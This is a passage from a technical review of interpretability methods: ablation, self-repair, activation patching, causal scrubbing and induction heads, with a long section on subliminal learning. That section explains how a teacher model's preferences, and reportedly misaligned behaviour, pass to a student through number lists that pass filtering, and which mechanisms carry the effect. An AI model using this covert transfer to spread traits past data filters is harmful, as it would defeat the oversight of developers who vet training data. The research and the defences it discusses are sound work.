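The researchers compared when copying and suppression develop by following two fixed sets of heads through a separately trained 160-million-parameter model with more frequent checkpoints. They chose the copying heads at the checkpoint where the model's accuracy was lowest and the suppressing heads at the end of training. The copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint tested, while the suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. Because neither set changed, the differences between checkpoints can't come from testing different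 heads. But the method could miss heads that suppressed the repeated name earlier and later stopped.

The evidence for the copying heads is also weaker in the separately trained model than in the released one. For each model, Dahiya and Blondin compared their listed heads with 200 matched sets of heads from the same layers, with similar attention and output. In the released model, ablating the listed heads raised the logit difference by 1.092, while no matched set raised it by more than 0.056. In the separately trained model, ablating the listed heads raised it by 0.319, and the largest increase from a matched set was 0.316.

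The order in which copying and suppression develop does not show that copying leads to suppression. Dahiya and Blondin point out that testing this would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

Their results also suggest that information a probe can detect may not cause a model's error. At step 2,000, a linear probe could tell from the activity at the second "John" that the name had appeared before. If this information had caused the error, removing it should have helped, but subtracting the direction that the probe used lowered accuracy from 31.7% to as little as 23.0%.

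### Self-repair

The other heads in Singh and colleagues' network could make up for the loss of Head 3 because they already did much the same job. In self-repair, by contrast, components change what they do after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements.

"The Hydra Effect" measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer while all the other layers keep their normal activity. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also damage later layers, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

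In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the score lowers it by only about 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues call the response of the attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Researchers had earlier suggested that networks learn to repair themselves because of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

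One remedy is to ablate a component and its possible backups together, but there are far too many combinations to test them all. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start with a set of components S that researchers already know to be important. For every other head u, they calculate

growth(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S intact

Suppose a main head adds 1 to the score, and a backup head adds 1 only when the main head is missing. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the score by 1. Once the main head is ablated, the effect of ablating the backup therefore grows by 1 − 0 = 1, while the effect of ablating an irrelevant head grows by 0 − 0 = 0. Ablating single heads in the intact network could not distinguish the backup from the irrelevant head.

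Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three main heads and eight backups for the task with Mary and John. Removing the main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Conditional co-ablation ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the rate for conditional co-ablation was about 40%, so its ranking depends on which heads are missing.

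They then removed the main heads while holding the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal activity, so that those eight could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. This is good evidence that the heads they found do much of the repair.

The method works only if researchers already know which components to remove first, and the evidence beyond this example is weaker. The growth score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

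### Activity unlike anything the network produces

Self-repair can make a component look less important than it is. Unnatural activity can make a component look more important than it is, or make a mechanism appear where there is none. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily patching produces unnatural activity. Suppose a layer's normal activity always lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper also found that three widely used kinds of intervention move activity away from its normal range in real networks.

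This is harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore the unnatural part. If h is the normal activity, v the unnatural part and W the next layer's weights, then Wv = 0 means that W(h + v) = Wh. The danger is that the unnatural part may activate a route that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example in which activity (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

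- u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- u₂ = h₂ − 0.5
- u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network predicts class A if the outputs add up to more than zero. Inputs from class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs from class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The output of u₃ is zero for all four.

A common way to change a network's prediction from B to A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Unit u₃ then outputs 0.5, the other two units output zero, and the network predicts A. The prediction changed because of u₃, which no natural input activates, so the result does not show that the network normally uses this direction to recognise A.

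One check is to move the new activity to the nearest mixture of real class A patterns, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units then output zero, and the network no longer predicts A. Researchers can also look for units that become active only under the intervention. They can repeat the intervention in varied contexts too, since a hidden route may affect the output in only some of them.

Grant and colleagues also tried to keep patched activity closer to normal. Their patching method requires training, so they added a penalty during that training for distance from natural activity with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activity more natural without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task, training with only a version of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches worked better on unfamiliar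 classes. A small departure from normal activity can still activate a hidden route.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Grant and colleagues modified distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction of activity that produces the intended answers when patched. The search rewards any direction that works, whether or not the network normally uses it. Grant and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that such a patch can combine activity that later layers ignore with a dormant pathway. A dormant pathway can affect the output but normally has the same activity on every input.

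An example with two neurons shows the problem. Suppose n₁ is 1 when the right answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but the output depends only on n₂, which is always 0. Patching n₁ from a Mary input into a John input has no effect because the output doesn't depend on n₁. Patching n₂ has no effect either, because its value is the same on both inputs.

Now suppose the researcher patches the direction (1, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between the two neurons' axes. The Mary activity (1, 0) and the John activity (−1, 0) differ by √2 along this direction. The patch therefore adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2, or (1, 1), to the John activity, which becomes (0, 1). n₂ is now 1, a value it never takes on a natural input, and the output changes.

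The patched direction only appears to be part of the mechanism. A probe could decode the right name from it, and patching it changes the output, but the information comes from n₁ and the effect from n₂, and nothing connects the two in the unpatched network. The researcher can show this by removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. This leaves only n₂, and patching n₂ from one natural input to another changes nothing.

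## Subliminal learning: one effect tested in many ways

Researchers have applied most of these interventions to one effect, subliminal learning. A language model that has been told to love owls writes lists of numbers. A second model trains on the lists and starts to prefer owls too, although the lists never mention animals. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reported the effect, and other researchers have since proposed at least half a dozen explanations. Some of the supporting experiments seem to contradict each other.

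### The effect and its controls

The experiment uses a teacher and a student, which usually start as copies of the same model. The researcher gives the teacher a trait, such as a favourite animal, through an instruction or extra training. The teacher then continues thousands of short number sequences, and a filter discards replies that contain anything but numbers. The student trains on the remaining replies, without the instruction, and then answers questions about its favourite animal.

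Training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, so the main control is a student whose teacher had no trait. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained this control and a student whose teacher preferred cats, both from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the other student in 91.1%.

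Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, and that traits could also pass through computer code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. They read many examples and asked language models to look for the trait, but found no reliable sign of it. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues inferred that the lists contain patterns specific to one model.

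### Handwritten digits and a theorem

The effect also appears in a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. Besides its ten class outputs, the network has auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits in the usual way. Its training loss doesn't include the auxiliary outputs, but they change because training changes the earlier layers that feed into them.

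The student starts with the weights the teacher had before training. It is trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Its training includes no digits, labels or class outputs, yet it classifies digits far better than chance. In Li, Ying and colleagues' version, it reached 75.16% accuracy.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Write θ₀ for the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ for the teacher's weights after a little training. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs for one noise image. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared error, with learning rate η, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

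Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the step never points away from the teacher.

For example, suppose a network has two weights and outputs their sum. If training changed the teacher's weights by +3 and −1, its output rose by 2. With η = 0.1, the student's update adds 0.2 to each weight. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the squared distance between the two networks' weights still falls from 10 to 9.28.

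This theorem assumes that the teacher and student share an initialisation, so the gap between their outputs comes only from the teacher's training. If the student starts elsewhere, the gap also reflects the different start, and the inequality no longer follows. This does not imply that transfer will fail. The failed transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 does not show that a shared start is necessary either, because those models differ in much more than their starting weights.

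### Entangled tokens

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues) proposes that the preference passes from teacher to student through particular numbers. A language model scores tens of thousands of tokens using only a few thousand dimensions of activity, so it can't adjust every score independently. Raising the score of "owl" may also raise that of "087". An owl-loving teacher would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to say "owl".

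To test this, they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, and its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. Similar prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in the lists written by teachers that loved that animal. So the link between numbers and animals is real, but telling a model that it loves a number is very different from training it on lists where that number is slightly more common.

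Another experiment changed the lists themselves. Because entangled numbers usually have a low probability, Zur and colleagues prevented the teacher, based on GPT-4.1 nano, from writing any token with a probability below 5%. Transfer fell from 60% to about 28%. But this removed all unlikely tokens, whether entangled or not. Schrodi and colleagues ran a more specific test by training students only on tokens that were not entangled. The preference still transferred, according to Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, so transfer does not require entangled tokens.

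The frequencies of the numbers may still matter, though how much varies between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random, matching how often a biased teacher used each number. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. In three small Pythia models, students still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as they did from the teacher's real lists. In four OLMo models, they acquired only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies had found that shuffling numbers across lists removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma.

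### Divergence tokens

A cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write the same token at most positions in a list. Schrodi and colleagues call the exceptions "divergence tokens". *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tokens make up about 5% of the data.

Schrodi and colleagues tested whether these tokens are necessary by masking them, so that the student still reads them but does not learn to predict them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that this mostly removed the transfer. A good control would mask the same number of other tokens. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) makes a related comparison between several methods of choosing which tokens to filter out. For most animals and models, removing divergence tokens worked better than the other methods, including removing the tokens with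 the greatest estimated influence on training. However, finding divergence tokens requires other teachers for comparison, which is difficult without knowing which trait to look for.

This is good evidence about where the signal is in the data, but it doesn't explain how a few numbers produce a preference for cats. Any explanation in which students learn from their teacher's peculiar choices predicts that masking those choices will reduce transfer.

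Mixing data from several teachers also does little to distinguish between the explanations. If ten teachers with different favourite animals each write a tenth of the lists, each preference should transfer less, whichever explanation is right. A more informative experiment would keep the number of lists from the cat-loving teacher constant and compare two mixtures, one with added lists from unbiased teachers and one with added lists from teachers that love other animals. If the student trained on the second mixture had a weaker preference for cats, this would suggest that the teachers' signals interfere with each other, beyond the effect of dilution.

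### How one layer can be sufficient without being necessary

Schrodi and colleagues also found that early layers are especially important, and that training just one of them can be enough for transfer. An obvious defence is to freeze the early layers. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried freezing layers in students trained on animal-loving teachers' solutions to maths problems. Freezing reduced transfer only partially, and the more layers they froze, the less maths the students learned. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the students' reduced capacity to learn, a common problem with freezing.

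Yanagisawa and colleagues got better results by penalising students for moving away from the original model's predictions, most strongly early in training. Across five models, this cut the average rise in the target preference from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points. Maths improved almost as much as it did without the penalty, by 22.2 points compared with 23.0.

Training one early layer can be sufficient for transfer, yet freezing layers does not reliably prevent it. Both can be true because every layer of a transformer adds to the same stream of activity. Suppose a preference for cats appears when this activity shifts by 1.0 in some direction, and that layer 3 and layer 10 can each learn to produce the shift. Either layer is then sufficient, and neither is necessary. If only layer 3 trains, it learns to add 1.0. If layer 3 is frozen, layer 10 can add 1.0 instead. If both train, they might add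 0.6 and 0.4.

Results can look different in a student that has finished training, because no other layer can then learn to take over. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied students trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This common method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α scales the addition, and the rank r limits how many directions it can use. Because the additions are separate from the original weights, researchers can switch them off at chosen layers and positions.

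The students' training examples had all begun with an instruction that called the model "Qwen". When Nief and colleagues kept the additions only at that word, and only in the feed-forward layers of the first half of the network, most of the preference remained. When they removed only those additions, the preference disappeared. In the finished student, those few additions were therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for the preference, though the others might have produced it if they had not interfered with each other.

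They also patched the output of these early layers into the original model, this time with an instruction that called the model "ChatGPT". Patching produced the preference at many positions in the prompt, but not at the last token before the answer. Later attention layers therefore seem to help pass the signal on.

### New starting weights for one part of the student

In Cloud and colleagues' digit experiment, the student and teacher started with identical weights. Brockers and colleagues tested which of these weights mattered by giving different parts of the student new random weights before it trained.

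The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, followed by separate auxiliary and class heads. The teacher trained on the digits for five passes, and the student then trained on 300,000 noise images. The researchers repeated each condition with 20 seeds and different numbers of auxiliary outputs.

| Part of the student with new starting weights | Student's accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches the teacher's as auxiliary outputs are added |
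| Either hidden layer, or both | Lower, but recovers with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Strongly suppressed |
| Class head | At chance with any number of auxiliary outputs |

The second row shows that transfer can occur without shared starting weights in the hidden layers. Brockers and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on compatible output heads.

A simplified case shows why the auxiliary head matters. Let z_T and z_S be the final representations of the teacher and student, and let A be their shared auxiliary head. Training pushes the student towards A·z_S = A·z_T. If A has at least as many outputs as the representation has dimensions, this generally requires z_S = z_T, even if the student's hidden layers started with different weights. The student's class head can then use the representation much as the teacher's does. Fewer auxiliary outputs provide less information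 about the teacher's representation.

Now suppose the student has a different auxiliary head, B, which stays fixed. The same training pushes the student towards B·z_S = A·z_T. If B is invertible, then z_S = B⁻¹A·z_T, a distorted copy of z_T that the class head cannot classify properly. In the experiment, the auxiliary head was also trainable, so it could correct some of the mismatch.

The class-head result is much weaker evidence. The student trains only through its auxiliary outputs, so its class head never receives a gradient and keeps its initial weights. A student with a random class head would score at chance even if its body perfectly matched the teacher's. Explanations based on shared initialisation and those based on compatible heads predict this equally well, so the result does little to separate them. Giving the student the teacher's trained class head would better test what its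 body had learned. Researchers could also train a new class head on labelled digits, with controls for what that head learns by itself.

Brockers and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to each head, and accuracy fell steadily. Training partly restored the auxiliary head's match with the teacher's, but not the class head's. Transfer still occurred when the student shared only its heads with the teacher and either had one more or one fewer hidden layer or was a convolutional network. It failed when the student's first hidden layer was too narrow to match the teacher, or so wide that the student overfitted the noise.

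Sharing all the starting weights is not sufficient for transfer either. Making the final representation very large eventually destroyed transfer, although the teacher still classified digits well. The teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head had both moved further from their starting weights. To see which change mattered more, Brockers and colleagues froze each head separately. Freezing the auxiliary head made the decline much slower, but it was still severe when they froze the class head instead. Some decline remained with both frozen, so movement in the heads was not the only cause.

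### What the kernel account explains

Li, Ying and colleagues reached a different conclusion from their own digit experiments, calling shared initialisation a strict prerequisite. The table shows their results.

| Condition | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Shared starting weights, normal training | 75.16% |
| No training on the teacher's outputs | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Body frozen, auxiliary head trained | 8.37% |
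| Both heads frozen, body trained | 73.11% |

The result for different starting weights does not contradict Brockers and colleagues. If every weight is different, the heads are different too, so both explanations predict failure.

When the body is frozen, neither it nor the class head can change, so the digit predictions stay exactly as they were and the score is 8.37%, the same as with no training. This result is therefore not really evidence for either explanation. The last row is more useful because it shows that the auxiliary head hardly needs to learn. That fits the explanation based on compatible heads, since frozen heads stay compatible.

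Li, Ying and colleagues explain transfer with a kernel K, which measures how similarly changes to the body's weights affect the representations of two inputs, here a digit and a noise image. Let W_z be the class head, W_h the auxiliary head, and M = W_z·K·W_hᵀ. After one small step from a shared start, the student's class scores for the digit change by roughly

−c · MMᵀg

where c is a positive number and g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to those scores. Since gᵀMMᵀg = ‖Mᵀg‖², which cannot be negative, a small enough step should not make the student worse on that digit. This extends Cloud and colleagues' theorem from weights to class scores.

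The kernel account also predicts that having very few auxiliary outputs will limit transfer, because the rank of M cannot exceed their number. Accuracy did rise sharply as the number increased from 1 to 10. The account also predicts that the student will learn more from random noise than from real digits, because noise affects more directions in the body. The experiments confirmed this prediction.

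Li, Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. Students preferred cats in 90.8% of answers after training on replies to random numbers, 63.1% after replies to gibberish, and 34.3% after replies to medical questions. The kernel account can explain this order, but medical questions may also leave the teacher less freedom in what to write, giving its preference fewer chances to affect the text.

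Like the theorem, this calculation assumes that the teacher and student have a shared start, so K is the same for both. Without a shared start, the expression no longer has the form MMᵀ, and the guarantee is lost. Brockers and colleagues' experiments show that transfer can still happen in that case.

### Changing starting weights and data order in Pythia

"Shared initialisation" can mean two things for language models. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student start from the same pretrained model. Two models can also share only their random weights from before pretraining, and then become very different because their training text is presented in a different order.

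Tang and colleagues used Pythia models with 160 million parameters to separate the effects of starting weights and data order. Some released models were supposed to differ from the original only in their starting weights, but the team found that these models used the same weight seed as the original. They trained two replacements, along with a new copy of the original for comparison.

They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

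| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In every row, far more students succeeded than chance would produce, so the effect requires neither shared starting weights nor a shared data order. Shared starting weights helped a lot, but changing only the data order still reduced the median increase from 35.3 points to 6.0.

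The medians leave out unsuccessful students, so they overstate the typical effect. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Earlier studies that found no transfer between models may have missed an effect this small.

Shared starting weights did not give the same advantage in OLMo. 37% of students scored above every control when models shared starting weights but trained on different collections of text, compared with 48% when they shared the text but not the starting weights.

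Tang and colleagues also used different checkpoints of the same model as teacher and student. Pythia's checkpoint at step 85,000 taught later checkpoints better than it taught itself, and learned little from any teacher. If transfer from a model to itself is weak, the model may be a poor teacher, a poor student or both, and an experiment that uses the same checkpoint for both roles cannot show which.

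### Does the student learn a steering vector?

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activity. They measured how an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's average activity (v_teacher), then measured the shift that training produces in the student (v_student). The two shifts pointed in similar directions.

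When the researchers removed v_teacher from the teacher's activity as it wrote its lists, students acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had its instruction. Adding v_teacher to a model without the instruction was enough to make its lists transmit the preference.

Blank and colleagues replaced the finished student's activity along v_student with the original model's activity in that direction. This removed more than half of the preference, and was less likely to create unnatural activity than setting that direction to zero. Adding v_student to the original model made it prefer cats more often, but did not reproduce the whole effect in Qwen. The vectors clearly contribute to transfer, but the researchers do not claim to have explained all of it with them.

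*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) compares teachers given a steering vector with teachers given an instruction. Students of the steered teachers learned a shift very similar to the vector, strongest at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of the instructed teachers showed no comparable match, even though they acquired the preference at least as well.

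This comparison may have used the wrong vector for the instructed teachers. Hadley and Gultepe calculated it from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues used the instruction that gave the teacher its preference. The two kinds of prompt could produce different shifts. Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on the instructed teachers' lists, which is a stronger objection to the steering-vector account. The studies mostly used different models, so both results could be right.

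Blank and colleagues also found that animals whose vectors worked well for steering tended to transfer well. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia, but it disappeared once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference. A strong preference might make both steering and transfer easier, so the correlation adds little to the evidence from the direct interventions.

In their other experiment, Hadley and Gultepe tested what kind of connection carries the signal. A cat-loving teacher might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or because of an arbitrary quirk in its weights. They added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student, which should weaken meaningful connections but create more shared quirks. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This is evidence that arbitrary quirks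 play a role, but noise might also make a model's preferences easier to change. Giving the teacher and student different noise of the same size would help separate these explanations.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues found that transfer increased and then decreased as they raised the rank of the student's LoRA additions. When they trained all the student's weights instead, they found no transfer. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

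In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed that the learning rate had confounded this comparison. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

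However, training all the weights also produced strong transfer when there were 500,000 different lists. LoRA is therefore not necessary, but it greatly reduces the data needed. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the student favours simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the lists than memorising them. Penalising the size of the weight changes had a similar effect, and let high-rank students acquire a preference they otherwise barely learned.

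Researchers also disagreed about optimisers, the methods that turn gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues argued that transfer in language models needs an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that such an optimiser was not strictly necessary when the teacher had a steering vector. Feng and colleagues then obtained transfer from an instructed teacher with plain gradient descent when they used 100,000 different lists, but not when they repeated 10,000 lists for the same number of steps. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in Pythia when they trained all its weights with plain gradient descent.

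Nief and colleagues' evidence that context matters does not depend on their claim about rank. In one experiment, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as training, but in 12.9% when it had no instruction. A study that changes the instruction could therefore miss a preference the student has learned.

### Small classifiers and language models

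Some of these disagreements are unrelated to the difference between small classifiers and language models. Both Brockers et al. and Li, Ying et al. used digit classifiers, but only Brockers et al. changed the starting weights one part at a time. The dispute about LoRA rank involved a single language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and came from the choice of learning rate.

The optimiser's effect probably depends more on the type of network. Cloud and colleagues found that even one step of plain gradient descent could produce transfer in small networks, whereas language models seem to need much more data or a carefully chosen learning rate. The best LoRA rank also differs. In Feng and colleagues' digit experiment, transfer was strongest at ranks between 8 and 64, while animal preferences transferred best at rank 1. They suggest that learning to classify ten digits requires more directions than learning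 to prefer one animal.

The digit networks and language models also differ in their output heads. In the digit networks, the auxiliary head starts with random weights and training the teacher doesn't update them, so there is little reason to expect a student with a different random head to be compatible with the teacher. A language model uses one head to score both numbers and animals, and pretraining shapes all of it, so two models trained on similar text might develop compatible heads even if they started with different weights.

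Brockers and colleagues suggest that the parts of a language model's head that score numbers could act like the auxiliary head, and those that score animals like the class head. This might explain the weak transfer between Pythia models with different starting weights, but reinitialising a language model's whole head disrupts both parts at once. Researchers could instead test the idea by pretraining pairs of models with different bodies, giving some pairs the same frozen head and others different frozen heads. If compatible heads matter in language models too, preferences should transfer better between models that share a head.

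## What makes a causal case strong

Some disputes over subliminal learning arose because researchers made a causal claim before anyone had found its confounders, such as the learning rate in the comparison of LoRA ranks. It helps if authors grade their own evidence from the start. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) did this for the claim that induction heads drive much of language models' in-context learning. Induction heads copy whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

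"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" separates a weak claim, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, from a strong one, that they account for most of it. The paper gives six arguments based on 34 models, from one-layer networks to one with 13 billion parameters.

### Six arguments about induction heads

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before this period, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) easier to predict than the 50th. Afterward it was about 0.4 nats easier, and the gap stayed the same for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

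This comparison is observational, and Olsson and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They had few checkpoints for the large models, so two changes could easily seem to coincide. The models might also have learned a general ability to combine layers in this window, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

The next argument rests on a change to the architecture. An induction head has to compare the current token with the token just before each earlier position, which normally takes two layers. To make one layer enough, the researchers mixed each position's key with the key from the position before it:

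k′ⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

The change mixes each token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion that the model learns for each head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. But the change could help in other ways than by helping a head find the token that came next, because it lets every head attend to pairs of tokens. A useful control would instead mix in the key from five positions back, which adds the same parameter without helping a head find the next token.

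"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" draws its strongest evidence from ablation. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In models that also have feed-forward layers, in-context learning could come from interactions between the two kinds of layer, so the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret. The paper reports no ablations for the full-scale models.

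The remaining arguments are looser. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copy random sequences also helped with translation or matched lines of text by their pattern. The weights of small models explain how an induction head copies, and the same mechanism could plausibly work on more abstract features. The measurements also look alike in small and large models, which suggests that the mechanism is the same.

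The table gives the authors' grades for the strong claim.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and ability appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changed architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No grade |
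| Examples of abstract copying | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| Analysis of the weights | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
| Extrapolation from small models | No grade | No grade | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Each overall grade is the grade of the strongest argument, so the strong claim for large models depends mainly on timing. Each model had only one training run, but the same pattern appeared in so many different models that a lucky seed is unlikely to explain it.

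### What later work changed

Later experiments support a causal role for induction heads in small models, but suggest that other components matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the strongest induction head in several small models and compared the damage to copying with the damage from ablating each of 24 random heads. The effect was significant in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. All three significant results had a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with 24 random heads (1/25). Ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer did about as much damage or more. Induction heads may still be important in GPT-2, since the remaining ones may have made up for the missing one, as in Singh and colleagues' network.

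Preventing induction heads from forming was difficult. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reinitialised heads during training once they began to behave like induction heads, and the model ended up with more of them than usual. In another experiment, the researchers penalised the attention pattern that identifies induction heads. At two penalty strengths, the pattern weakened, but the model still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from neighbouring positions. The score used to detect induction heads can therefore fall while the model still copies.

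*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a built-in component for copying. These models copied better than ordinary models but had only 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. Induction heads seem to be the usual way for a transformer to learn copying, but not the only possible one.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) revised the account of what these heads copy. Some copy single tokens, while others copy whole words or concepts and are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The researchers suggest that the concept-level heads may matter more for in-context learning in general. The 2022 results hint at this division. The head that helped with translation scored only 0.20 for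 literal copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that mainly repeated text.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating a head can show that it matters, but not that an explanation of how it works is complete. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests the whole explanation by replacing all the activity that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher can replace A's activity with its activity on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. B's activity can come from any input whose second number is above 3, and C's from any input at all.

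Causal scrubbing chooses such replacements at random and makes them all at once, working backwards from the output to the input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. If performance falls, the hypothesis is incomplete or contains an error.

Redwood Research applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, using text where induction was likely to help. The simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of the model's performance, so it was far from a full explanation even in a model this small. A revised account recovered 86%. In it, heads could match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and their queries and values could also use what the first layer had computed at the same position. It also gave special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token.

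A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If the prompts that mention a bank are exactly the ones that mention money, the test can't distinguish a part that detects banks from one that detects money. It can also miss parts whose effects cancel. Suppose the main part adds 3 to the score of the right name, a second part subtracts 1, and a third adds 1, for a total of 3. If the hypothesis includes only the main part, the researcher can take the other two parts' activity from unrelated prompts, where they affect the scores of other names. The right name still scores 3, so the hypothesis seems complete even though it omits two parts.

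Averages can hide errors too. If a network gets 80% of one half of the prompts right and 40% of the other half, and the replacements change both figures to 60%, its average stays at 60%. Comparing performance prompt by prompt would reveal the problem. Redwood Research also suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the result most, so that the hypothesis can't pass by leaving out an inconvenient part.

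### Why several mechanisms can pass the same tests

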